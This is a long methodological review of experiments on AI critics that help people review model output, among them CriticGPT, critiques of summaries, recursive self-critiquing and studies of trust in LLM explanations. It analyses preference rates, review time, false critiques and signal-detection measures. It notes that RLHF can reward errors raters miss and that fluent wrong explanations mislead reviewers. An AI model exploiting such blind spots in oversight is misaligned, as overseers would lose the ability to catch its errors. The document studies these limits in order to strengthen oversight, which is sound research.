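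However, adding a human did not visibly improve the overall preference rate. The team's rate against contractors is 2.4 points below that of CriticGPT alone, which is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 3.3 points). The researchers do not tabulate a direct comparison between the team and CriticGPT, but the Elo formula implies that raters would choose CriticGPT's critique about 52.5% of the time.

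OpenAI describes the 60.4% result in its public summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), by saying that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure is how often a second contractor preferred the assisted critique. It could reflect a small improvement in most reviews or a large improvement in a few, and it does not mean that assisted reviewers found 60% more bugs or judged the code correctly 60% of the time.

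### What the human added

A benefit appears in the answers to the separate questions but not in the overall rating. On the natural bugs, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Contractors alone produced far fewer nitpicks and fake problems than either model. Contractors working with CriticGPT produced more of these than contractors alone but fewer than CriticGPT.

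McAleese and colleagues summarize this result by writing that the teams move beyond the "model-only" Pareto frontier. A Pareto frontier is the set of options for which improving one measure means worsening another. The researchers drew it by plotting how often critiques were comprehensive against how often they contained spurious claims, with one point for each setting of the length bonus. Moving along the curve increases both coverage and false claims. The following invented numbers show what is needed to get beyond the curve.

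| Source of critique (invented data) | Comprehensive | Contains a fake problem |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, 2 comments | 35% | 20% |
| Critic, 3 comments | 45% | 30% |
| Critic, 4 comments | 52% | 40% |
| Critic, 5 comments | 57% | 50% |
| Contractor alone | 25% | 8% |
| Team | 52% | 25% |

If a developer could tolerate fake problems in only 25% of critiques, the critic alone would be limited to between two and three comments per critique, and about 40% of its critiques would be comprehensive. The team reaches 52% with the same rate of fake problems. Giving half of the tasks to contractors and half to the four-comment critic would also fall short of the team, averaging fake problems in 24% of critiques but producing comprehensive critiques only 38.5% of the time. The team can outperform these alternatives only if the person removes false comments more often than true ones.

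The way contractors handled the pre-filled critiques fits this explanation. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited the wording or added comments of their own. Deleting comments can make a critique more accurate but not much more comprehensive, which would explain why the teams only matched CriticGPT on coverage. Similarly, assisted reviewers of the summaries adopted many of the model's critiques and edited few of them.

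The gain may be somewhat overstated because the people who judged whether a comment was a fake problem came from the same pool as the people who had filtered the comments. If a false claim about an unfamiliar Python library convinced the reviewer, it may well have convinced the rater too, and knowing the original bug would not help the rater judge a claim about something else. The measured rate of fake problems in the team's critiques may therefore be too low. A check by people who know the relevant library would show how much of the improvement is real.

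The frontier is also specific to these models. On the natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search step could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, because training had made it more conservative. The search made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive. It also raised ChatGPT's coverage, but ChatGPT still did not reach high precision. A better critic would move the whole frontier, and the person might then have less to remove.

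### How strong the human baseline was

McAleese and colleagues call their contractors representative of the people who produced ChatGPT's training data, and say it is surely possible to find people who could beat the models. After reading the human critiques, they gave three main reasons, in order of importance, why contractors did worse. Contractors made fewer comments when they had no help, they sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required (of a particular Python library, for example), and some of the planted bugs were hard to find.

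Critiques with more claims catch more bugs, so some of the critics' lead over contractors may come from how much each wrote. Asking contractors for at least four comments might have narrowed the gap, with more false claims as the only drawback. A fairer test would compare contractors with a critic set to write critiques of the same length.

Human critiques in the training data average about 126 tokens, and model critiques in the same part of the data average about 310. Dividing the totals by the averages gives roughly 7,300 questions, with one human critique and three model critiques for each. This matches the structure of a tampering task, so the human critiques are probably contractors' descriptions of bugs they had just planted, not reviews by people who had to find them. The averages are consistent with the researchers' observation that people wrote less, but they do not measure the length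 of critiques in the contractor-alone arm.

It is also uncertain how hard the CriticGPT contractors tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists strong incentives, such as payment for high performance, among the ways to get the best from a human sample. The contractors had tools and plenty of time, but the researchers mention no bonus for finding bugs. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, set a more demanding baseline. Its developers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

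The right baseline depends on the claim. If a developer wants to know whether critiques would improve its contractors' labels, representative contractors are the correct comparison, since they will be doing the labelling. But a comparison with them cannot show that critics outperform human reviewers in general, because a team of library specialists might have caught more bugs than CriticGPT, or might have gained less from its help.

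### How the choice of bugs affects the comparison

The researchers describe the planted bugs as harder for people to catch and more severe on average. This could help or hurt the critic.

The tampering filter lowers the models' scores, because contractors were meant to keep only bugs that a critic sometimes missed. Much of the data targeted ChatGPT, and much of it targeted an early CriticGPT. The filter also lowers the contractors' score, because it made the bugs subtler for people. Only CriticGPT had the advantage of training mostly on bugs made in the same way. The researchers found that, as a result, CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

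Ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, even though it had no special training on such bugs and was one of the models that contractors had tried to fool. CriticGPT's familiarity with the test therefore cannot fully explain the contractors' poor results.

The natural set is biased in favour of people because contractors had already found every bug in it. It leaves out any error that the whole pool of contractors would have overlooked, which is where a critic would be most useful. The 62.8% preference rate therefore probably understates how far the critic would lead on all the errors that ChatGPT makes. The critic can also raise a new and correct objection, but it gets credit only if the rater recognizes the problem as real.

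Trębacz and colleagues found the same difficulty with their later reviewer, which they tested on issues that people had already identified. They acknowledge that such a set cannot show whether the reviewer's new findings are correct. ReviewBench, a benchmark for AI code reviewers, is an attempt to get round this by collecting known issues from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). An AI judge decides whether to credit findings outside that collection. This catches more of what people miss, but some of the credit depends on another model's judgement.

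The critic models beat the contractors on both sets of bugs. Together the results are more persuasive than either alone, because one set contained only bugs that people had already caught, which should have given people the advantage.

Planted bugs can be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared the two in hardware designs, with twelve AI models as reviewers. The planted bugs were small mechanical changes to correct code, such as a swapped operator, and the real bugs were errors that language models had made on the same designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. The OpenAI contractors wrote their bugs by hand and tested them against a critic, and those bugs were harder to find than real ones, at least for human reviewers. Studies that use planted bugs should therefore describe how the bugs were made.

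McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs that look more like a model's own errors, but leave this to future work. *BugPilot* (2025) is a step in that direction. It used a language model to help sort bugs into types, and found that its generated bugs were spread more evenly across types than earlier synthetic ones and were closer to the mix found in real software. This doesn't show that the bugs are as hard for a reviewer to notice as real ones.

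Like the planted-flaw check on the summaries, the main comparison uses only flawed answers, so it cannot show how often each arm would object to sound code. Raters did penalize false claims, but only in critiques of code with a real bug. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) shows why the rate of objections to sound code matters. In one test, eight readings by an AI auditor caught 30.0% of the defective programs, up from 10.7% with one reading, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. In RLHF, where many answers contain no severe issue, the contractors' restraint could be more valuable than it appears in a test of only buggy code.

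### How well the raters agreed

The researchers had pairs of contractors rate the same critiques and measured how often they agreed. Agreement was much higher on whether a critique included the known bug than on other questions, such as whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They disagreed most often when the critiques were of poorly rated answers from ordinary ChatGPT data, where nobody had written a good description of the bug. They agreed significantly more often on planted bugs that came with a description.

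As with the summaries, random disagreement shrinks the differences between arms. If a third of the raters' choices were random, an observed rate of 62.8% would correspond to about 69% among the rest. The preference rates in the table may therefore understate how clearly a careful rater would separate the arms. Adding raters would not, however, remove the effect of a shared taste for a particular style. McAleese and colleagues warn that stylistic factors affect preference rates and can make models look better than they are. Blinding hides who wrote a critique but not its style, and raters may easily tell a long critique in CriticGPT's usual manner from a contractor's short one.

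This concern is smaller for the comparison between the team and CriticGPT, because the team's critiques began as CriticGPT's own text. It is smaller still for the question about the known bug, which has a definite answer regardless of how well the critique reads. The finding that critics caught more of the planted bugs than contractors did is therefore the most secure result in the study. The reduction in nitpicks and fake problems is less secure, because raters had no reference description to help them judge those claims and agreed less about nitpicks than about the known bug.

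## Equal review time and accuracy of the final verdict

Critiques helped reviewers report more flaws in summaries, and contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete code reviews than contractors working alone. But the assisted reviewers may have done better because they worked longer, and finding more flaws may not make the final verdict more accurate. There is less evidence on whether critiques help when review time is equal, or whether they improve the verdict, than on whether they help reviewers find flaws, and some of it is negative.

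### Four ways to control for time

The loosest method is to let reviewers take as long as they like and record their times. If both arms take about the same time, extra minutes cannot explain a gain in the assisted arm. If the times differ, the experimenters cannot know what the unassisted reviewers would have found had they stayed longer. Even when the times are equal, reviewers may spend them differently. In a six-minute review, an assisted reviewer may spend two minutes reading critiques, while an unassisted reviewer spends two minutes typing.

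If every reviewer gets the same fixed time, say ten minutes, the study shows how critiques affect accuracy only at that length. A short limit tends to make critiques look more helpful, because unassisted reviewers run out of time before they reach flaws they would have found with more time. A very short limit can make critiques look less helpful, because assisted reviewers have no time to check the critic's claims.

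Under equal paid effort, experimenters spend the cost of assistance on more unassisted people and pool their work, so a developer can compare two uses of the same budget. In Jain and colleagues' study, unassisted raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 5.5 points but took roughly 13 minutes of human work per sentence. An assistant that added five points but took fifteen minutes per sentence would therefore be worse value than a few more raters. Pooling also differs from giving one person more time, because a second reviewer may know things that the first does not.

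In the most informative design, experimenters randomly assign reviewers to several time limits, with and without critiques, and plot the number of flaws found against the minutes allowed. The invented numbers below show why one time limit is not enough.

| Minutes allowed (invented data) | Unassisted | Assisted, if critiques only speed up the search | Assisted, if critiques reveal flaws reviewers would never find |
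|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| 15 | 38% | 55% | 56% |
| 30 | 52% | 60% | 70% |
| 60 | 59% | 60% | 77% |

The two kinds of critic look identical at six minutes, but after an hour one has added one point of accuracy and the other has added 18. Only the second would extend human judgement to answers that people could not evaluate on their own. Testing four time limits with two arms takes eight conditions, which is expensive, and neither OpenAI study plotted accuracy against review time.

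Experimenters cannot work out how review time affects accuracy from reviews in which people chose their own pace, because people spend longer on what they find hard. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly, but this may be because people who were already struggling kept talking to the model, not because the extra conversation harmed them.

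### Timing in the summarization study

Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and recorded how long reviewers took. Their clearest timing data come from a run before the main experiment, in which reviewers saw zero, four or eight critiques. The margins are one standard error.

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported | Flaws per minute (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.118 |
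| 4 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 0.209 |

Reviewers with eight critiques reported 77% more flaws than unassisted reviewers in almost exactly the same time, so extra time is not a plausible explanation for the gain. Neither is chance, because the gain is about six standard errors. Reviewers with four critiques were about half a minute faster than unassisted reviewers, but that difference is only about one standard error.

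The first four critiques helped reviewers find 0.32 more flaws per summary, and the next four added 0.25. Reviewing with the extra four took roughly 0.4 minutes longer, a difference that is also within the noise. A longer list might have added even less or started to slow reviewers down, but Saunders and colleagues report no run with more than eight critiques.

These are counts of flaws that reviewers reported, and nobody checked in this run whether the flaws were real. One-click reporting may also account for some of the rise in flaws per minute. The interface also mattered in a side experiment, in which the researchers retrained the model to attach supporting quotations to its critiques, with buttons that scrolled to the right place in the passage. The quotations did not change how many flaws reviewers found, but they saved a little under a minute. Simply highlighting the longest stretches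 of text shared by the critique and the passage saved nearly as much. Most of the saving therefore came from helping people find their place in the text, which can be done without a language model.

In the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues report that assistance did not appreciably change review time. Assisted reviewers took slightly longer, which the researchers attribute to their writing more critiques. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute of work. The researchers excluded reviews that lasted more than an hour because the reviewer had probably taken a break or the timer had failed.

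The one-hour cut-off is reasonable but can distort the comparison between arms. In a set of 100 reviews averaging six minutes, one 90-minute review would raise the average by more than 0.8 minutes, which exceeds every difference between arms in the table. The researchers do not report how many reviews they removed from each arm. The cut-off also keeps reviews whose times are inflated by a twenty-minute break.

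### Why adjusting for flaws found is not a time control

Saunders and colleagues add that any effect of assistance on time goes away once they control for the number of critiques found. This adjustment compares the time taken by assisted and unassisted reviewers who found the same number of critiques. It does not test whether assisted reviewers find more in the same amount of time, which is what a time control tests.

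Assistance changes how many flaws reviewers report, so matching assisted and unassisted reviewers on that number compares different kinds of reviewer. In an invented example, half the reviewers are careful and half are hurried. Without critiques, careful reviewers take seven minutes and report two flaws, and hurried reviewers take six minutes and report one. With critiques, every reviewer takes one minute longer and reports one more flaw. Among reviewers who report two flaws, the unassisted ones are careful and the assisted ones are hurried, and both groups take seven minutes. The matched comparison therefore shows no difference in time, although critiques added a minute to every review.

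The one-minute relation is ambiguous in the same way. Each reported flaw needs a severity rating and a category, so the extra minute may be the time it takes to write the flaw up. Or reviewers may find more flaws because they search for longer. A correlation cannot distinguish these explanations, but a fixed time limit could.

Assisted reviewers found the planted flaws more often in a similar amount of time, but the former colleague of the OpenAI team who discussed the paper on the Alignment Forum did not consider the time control very satisfying. That seems a fair criticism of the design. The data are still reassuring, because the unadjusted times were close and the earlier run found no difference between eight critiques and none. It remains unknown how much unassisted reviewers would have gained from another five or ten minutes. They were told to cover all possible critiques but missed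 almost three quarters of the planted flaws in the main experiment, so they had room to improve.

### The comparison experiment that OpenAI abandoned

Before the flaw-finding task, Saunders and colleagues tried one closer to RLHF, in which reviewers compared answers. They scored each reviewer against the pooled opinion of five unassisted people. Reviewers with critiques made these comparisons faster, but the researchers saw no such time saving when reviewers had to write critiques. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise.

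The result with human-written critiques shows that the set-up could detect an effect when the critiques were good enough, so the scoring cannot fully explain why it detected none with model-written critiques. The result does not show that critiques are worth the labour, because somebody had to read the passage to write them. An assisted reviewer in that arm benefited from two people's work, so the matching control would have been two unassisted reviewers.

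A rough calculation shows why Saunders and colleagues found the experiment too demanding to continue. If an unassisted reviewer agreed with the five-person verdict 80% of the time and critiques raised this to 83%, they would need about 1,300 comparisons in each arm to make the three-point gain twice its standard error. If both arms judged the same items, each item would need seven judgements, five for the reference verdict and one from each arm, for a total of more than 9,000. Saunders and colleagues note that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison.

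The scoring rule also undervalues critiques where they should be most useful. If all five unassisted people miss a subtle flaw, a reviewer who catches it with a critic's help is marked wrong. A larger panel would not fix this if the added people missed the flaw too. This is one reason to use tasks with an independent test of correctness, as the CriticGPT team did for part of its work.

### The missing time in the CriticGPT study

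McAleese and colleagues report that contractors took a median of around fifty minutes to write a critique. They give this figure when describing contractors' reviews in general or the shortcomings of those who worked without help. They give no separate time for contractors who began with CriticGPT's comments already in the response box. The main comparison between assisted and unassisted contractors therefore has no time control, not even recorded averages like those in the summarization study.

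The missing review time could make assistance look better or worse. If assisted contractors deleted a few comments and finished in 25 minutes, then assistance produced fuller reviews at half the labour cost. If they took 75 minutes because they had to investigate every claim, the extra time might account for some of the improvement, and a developer could have used it to assign a second contractor to half of the tasks.

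Lack of time probably does not explain why the unassisted contractors did worse. Answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, or about a page of code, and fifty minutes is a long time to review that much. The researchers attribute the worse performance partly to contractors not knowing particular Python libraries. Another half hour might not have fixed that, but a second contractor who knew the library could have helped. For this study, a control that matched total paid effort, for example by adding a second contractor, would have been more informative than one that gave the same person more time.

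McAleese and colleagues say that few studies follow a working review operation over a long period and track both contractors' productivity and the quality of the final model. Such a study would also show whether reviewers speed up as they learn which kinds of comments they can dismiss.

### Choosing the program that works

The CriticGPT team also ran a test with a fixed time limit and a verdict that could be scored as right or wrong. It used programming-contest problems, which come with test suites that show whether a solution works. The researchers sampled solutions to hard problems from a model until they had pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed. They then sampled a critique of each solution and showed both critiques to contractors from the usual pool, who had twenty minutes to choose the working solution and could not run the code.

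The critiques had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant, and the researchers call the results broadly negative. This is the only result from either OpenAI study that combines a fixed review time, an objective answer and a verdict between two pieces of work.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not spot the bugs because far more computation went into finding solutions than into critiquing them. They had to use hard problems to make the choice difficult for people under a reasonable time limit, and they had to sample a great many attempts to get correct solutions to those problems. The critic had only one attempt at each solution. It was also an early model of GPT-4's size, without the search procedure that later made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive. The team did not study in any depth whether giving the critic more computation would have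 changed the outcome.

The explanation is plausible, but it raises a problem for the use of critiques, which assumes that a critic can find a flaw whenever one exists. The researchers chose wrong programs that were hard to tell from right ones, and the critic failed on them too. RLHF selects in roughly the same way when it rewards errors that raters overlook.

The paired format may have made matters worse. One program in each pair was correct, so any claim that it contained a serious bug was false. Objections to both programs could help a contractor identify the correct one only if the objections to the failing program were more convincing. The main experiment did not test this, because its critiques addressed a single buggy answer.

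The researchers consider the result provisional, and they expect the set-up to become more useful as critics improve. Human accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, which leaves much room for a capable critic to help. A small, statistically insignificant effect is also compatible with a modest real benefit.

### Second looks at answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues found a more favourable result on ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code. They took a large set of answers that one contractor had rated "flawless" and had a version of CriticGPT, without the search step, critique each one. When the critique claimed a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without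 critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

The fourfold difference combines the effect of choosing which answers get a second review with the effect of helping the reviewer. The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic claimed a problem, whereas the 6% applies to answers rated "flawless" in general. If the critic chooses better than chance, the answers it picked were worse to begin with, and a second contractor would have marked down more than 6% of them even without a critique.

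The share of answers in which the critic claimed a problem, s, determines how much of the gap could be due to selecting those answers. Unassisted second contractors mark down 6% of all answers. If they would mark down a proportion x of the selected answers, then s × x cannot exceed 6%, so x is at most 6% divided by s. This assumes that both exercises used the same kind of answers and the same standard.

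| Share of answers in which the critic claimed a problem | Highest possible mark-down rate on those answers without critiques | Least that reading the critiques must have added |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | nothing |
| 50% | 12% | 12 points |
| 75% | 8% | 16 points |
| 100% | 6% | 18 points |

The researchers do not report the share. If it was a quarter or less, the critic's choice of answers could explain the entire difference, and the text of its critiques might have had no effect. If it was half, reading the critiques must have at least doubled the mark-downs.

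Even then, the extra mark-downs may not all be correct, because these answers had no planted flaw or test suite to check them against. The contractor with the critique also had an easier task, judging whether a problem already named mattered, while the contractor in the plain exercise had to rate the answer from scratch. Agreement with a persuasive but false claim would count towards the 24%. The team could have separated these effects by taking only the answers in which the critic claimed a problem and randomly assigning them to second reviews of equal length, with or without the critique.

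The finding is still useful to a developer who can re-check only a fraction of its data, because a second review directed by a critic was four times as likely to change a rating as an undirected one. McAleese and colleagues caught even more problems, with fewer hallucinated ones, by prioritizing answers whose critiques scored highly with their reward model. But the 24% is weak evidence that critiques make people more accurate.

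### Effort-matched votes in recursive self-critiquing

Some of the most careful accounting of human effort comes from *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), in which people critiqued other people's critiques. The researchers proposed that if judging a critique is easier than judging an answer, judging a critique of a critique should be easier still. (They are a different team from the Wen, Zhong and colleagues who studied raters before and after RLHF.) They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced data annotators, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations.

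The procedure builds up in layers:

1. Two people answer the question independently, with their reasoning.
2. Each of two others reads both answers, critiques them and gives an answer of their own.
3. A fifth person reads everything so far, critiques the two critiques and gives a final answer.

The fifth person in the chain benefits from the work of four others, so comparing their accuracy with that of someone answering alone would be unfair. Wen and colleagues therefore count each answer or critique as one unit of effort, for a total of five in the full chain. They compare the chain with a majority vote among five separate answers and with a vote among three critiques of the same two answers, both of which also take five units.

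| Question set | One answer | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |
| Average (derived) | 64.3% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% |

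The critique of critiques improves accuracy by an average of 16 points over a single answer, but by only 4.5 points over five pooled answers. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from using five people instead of one. There is a gain over the pooled answers in all five question sets, but the 4.5-point average is only about two standard errors, even if the vote itself has no error. The gain over three pooled critiques is 1.6 points, which is too small to support the claim that critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing an answer.

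The recorded times suggest that counting judgements instead of minutes did not bias the comparison. In Chinese reading, the average times for each step of the chain add up to about 74 minutes per question, against 89 for the vote of five separate answers. The chain was also faster in English reading, figure reasoning and the civil service questions, and about a minute slower in mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also set a limit of twenty minutes per question at each stage, but they enforced it only through deadlines for whole packages of questions, so people could spend more time on one question and less on another. In later trials with AI-written material, which followed the same procedure, the average time at several stages was above twenty minutes. The limit worked as a guideline, and the study is better described as recording time and matching effort than as fixing time.

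Those later trials come closer to AI-assisted critique. Two Qwen2.5 language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion, answered mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of the annotators, and then critiqued their own answers. People judged the AI's output at each layer. Wen and colleagues emphasize that these people were usually more accurate than the output they judged. In mathematics with the smaller model, for example, people who had seen two of its answers were right 53.1% of the time, while the answers were right 46.1% of the time. But these people had not yet seen any critiques, so critiques cannot explain the difference.

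The relevant comparison is between people who saw two AI answers and people who saw the same kind of answers along with the AI's critiques of them. The published percentages fit 64 questions in each condition. If that is the number, people answered correctly 159 times out of 256 (about 62%) without critiques and 165 times (about 64%) with them, across both subjects and both models. This difference is well within chance, and in English with the larger model, accuracy was slightly lower with critiques. People took 20.6 minutes on average without critiques and 19.7 with them. The trials had no effort-matched vote, and the models are small by current standards, so better critics might help more.

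This appears to be the only critique study from 2025 or 2026 that sets a review time. Other recent work on verdicts is no more encouraging. Recchia and colleagues gave two groups of people long answers written by a version of GPT-4 and let both research the answers online. One group also received structured guidance from the same model on how to check its claims, which is similar to a critique. The guidance gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people who read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it did no better overall than people who went straight to the conversation, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong, where a reviewer most needs help.

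## What wrong critiques do to reviewers

A false critique can persuade a reviewer to mark down a sound answer. A critic that misses a flaw can also do harm, because the reviewer may assume the answer has none. The two OpenAI studies, which checked accuracy mainly on flawed answers, provide little evidence about either risk.

### Three ways to study false critiques

The simplest method is to count the wrong critiques. Experimenters decide which of the claimed flaws are real and report how many are not. Saunders and colleagues did this and found 71% of critiques valid with assistance and 73% without. The CriticGPT raters who recorded fake problems did it too. Software can do some of the counting. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a detector for hallucinated code-review comments, which was tested on projects at the software company Atlassian. It scored 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines precision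 and recall, at an average cost of less than one cent. Its assessments matched developers' preferences about live comments only 67% of the time. Counting shows how many false claims a critic makes, or how many remain after the reviewer's filtering, but not whether they changed anyone's verdict.

Experimenters can also include sound answers to measure how often reviewers object when nothing is wrong. Critics need this test too, because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models reject correct programs, often with confident reasons that add requirements not in the task or speculate about failures.

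The most direct method is to show reviewers critiques that experimenters have deliberately chosen to be wrong or empty. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used a procedure that could produce the wrong ones. Language models introduced one type of error at a time into accurate human critiques of video captions, so that the researchers could measure the damage each type did. Those critiques guided a captioning model, but the same method could produce critiques for human reviewers.

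An empty critique, or placebo, looks like assistance but contains nothing specific to the answer. An example is "Check whether the answer leaves out anything important." Reviewers may read more carefully because they believe an AI is helping them. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even after the researchers told them to expect it to perform poorly. Part of the 50% rise in reported flaws in the summarization study could come from the same effect. Neither OpenAI study had an arm with deliberately wrong or empty critiques, and there appears to be no published trial of placebo critiques.

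### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

Signal detection theory uses two rates, and a study must include both flawed and sound answers to measure them. The hit rate is the share of flawed answers that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that they flag. The theory assumes that each answer seems faulty to the reviewer to some degree, and that the reviewer flags every answer that passes a personal threshold. It also assumes that flawed answers seem more faulty on average, but that some sound answers seem more faulty than some flawed ones.

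Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who cannot tell flawed answers from sound ones has a d′ of zero. Response bias is the position of the threshold:

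c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A high c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag anything.

In the invented example with 100 answers, critiques raised the reviewer's hit rate from 40% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%:

- unassisted: d′ = −0.253 − (−1.282) = 1.03, with c = 0.77;
- assisted: d′ = 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78, with c = 0.14.

The assisted reviewer flags more answers than the unassisted reviewer and is worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones, although both arms have a verdict accuracy of 65%. If the critiques had only made the reviewer readier to object, d′ would have stayed at 1.03, and a hit rate of 60% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 22%, or 11 of the 50 sound answers. The assisted reviewer flagged 15, and the four extra false alarms reflect the lower sensitivity. The pooled pair of unassisted reviewers also flagged more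 answers than one reviewer did, but their d′ was 1.07.

A real study of that size could not establish such a difference. With 50 flawed and 50 sound answers in each arm, the gap of 0.25 is about 0.6 standard errors. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the study would need roughly 1,000 answers per arm, even if every judgement were independent.

The formula also fails when a reviewer flags none of the sound answers, because z(0) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers. A reviewer who flags 0 of 50 sound answers then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5/51, or about 1%.

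A single pair of rates also can't show whether the theory's assumptions fit. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) collected more information by asking people who checked face-recognition matches to rate their certainty from −3 to 3. The researchers then calculated d′ and c at each of six thresholds on that scale. Saunders and colleagues already had reviewers rate summaries from 1 to 7, so critique studies could use the same method if researchers knew which answers were sound.

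### Accuracy when the assistant is wrong

The closest evidence on wrong critiques comes from experiments in which people decide whether to believe a language model's judgment of a claim or its answer to a question. These experiments measure how much fluent but mistaken reasoning persuades people. The results apply only partly to critiques, because the model's text usually defends a verdict instead of attacking an answer.

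Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online participants judge whether factual claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half were false. Each group of 16 received a different kind of help. ChatGPT's explanations, generated from Wikipedia passages, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

| What participants saw | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT got right | Accuracy on claims ChatGPT got wrong |
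|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help on the same claims, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they did not notice anything unusual.

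How accurate an assistant must be to help people depends on what it is compared with. Compared with no help, the explanations raised accuracy by 26 points where ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 where it was wrong, so they would help overall if ChatGPT was right more than 35% of the time. Compared with the passages, they raised accuracy by 8 points and lowered it by 19, which puts the break-even point at about 70%. Both thresholds assume that people would trust a less accurate assistant just as much, which is doubtful. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, not far above 70%, and overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%). Participants were faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

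*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) had better control over which answers were wrong. The researchers asked ChatGPT to argue for both the correct and the incorrect answer to each question, and randomly assigned 308 people to see one or the other, so the wrong answers were not attached to harder questions. Adding an explanation to a correct answer raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2%, and adding one to an incorrect answer lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2%. The loss may look small because most people accepted the wrong answer even without an explanation. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly.

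People sometimes caught a bad argument because it contradicted itself. One explanation put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Accuracy on wrong answers was 30.3% when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it did not. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that when participants reached the right verdict despite a wrong explanation, 40.7% of their stated reasons pointed to a contradiction. This defence will weaken as AI critiques become more consistent.

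In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates, who could not check the answers themselves, to judge an AI's answers to problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The figures below follow from the reported precision and recall, counting rejecting a wrong answer as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm.

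| What participants saw with the answer (derived figures) | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 48% | 35% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| The model's full reasoning | 45% | 24% | 0.58 | 0.42 |

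The researchers conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a signal detection analysis, however, the model's full reasoning has a slightly higher d′ (sensitivity) than the two-sided explanation, and no condition is reliably better than showing the answer alone, since the largest gain is only about 1.5 standard errors. The conditions differ more clearly in c (response bias). One-sided arguments and full reasoning made people more reluctant to reject any answer, while the two-sided explanation barely changed their willingness to do so.

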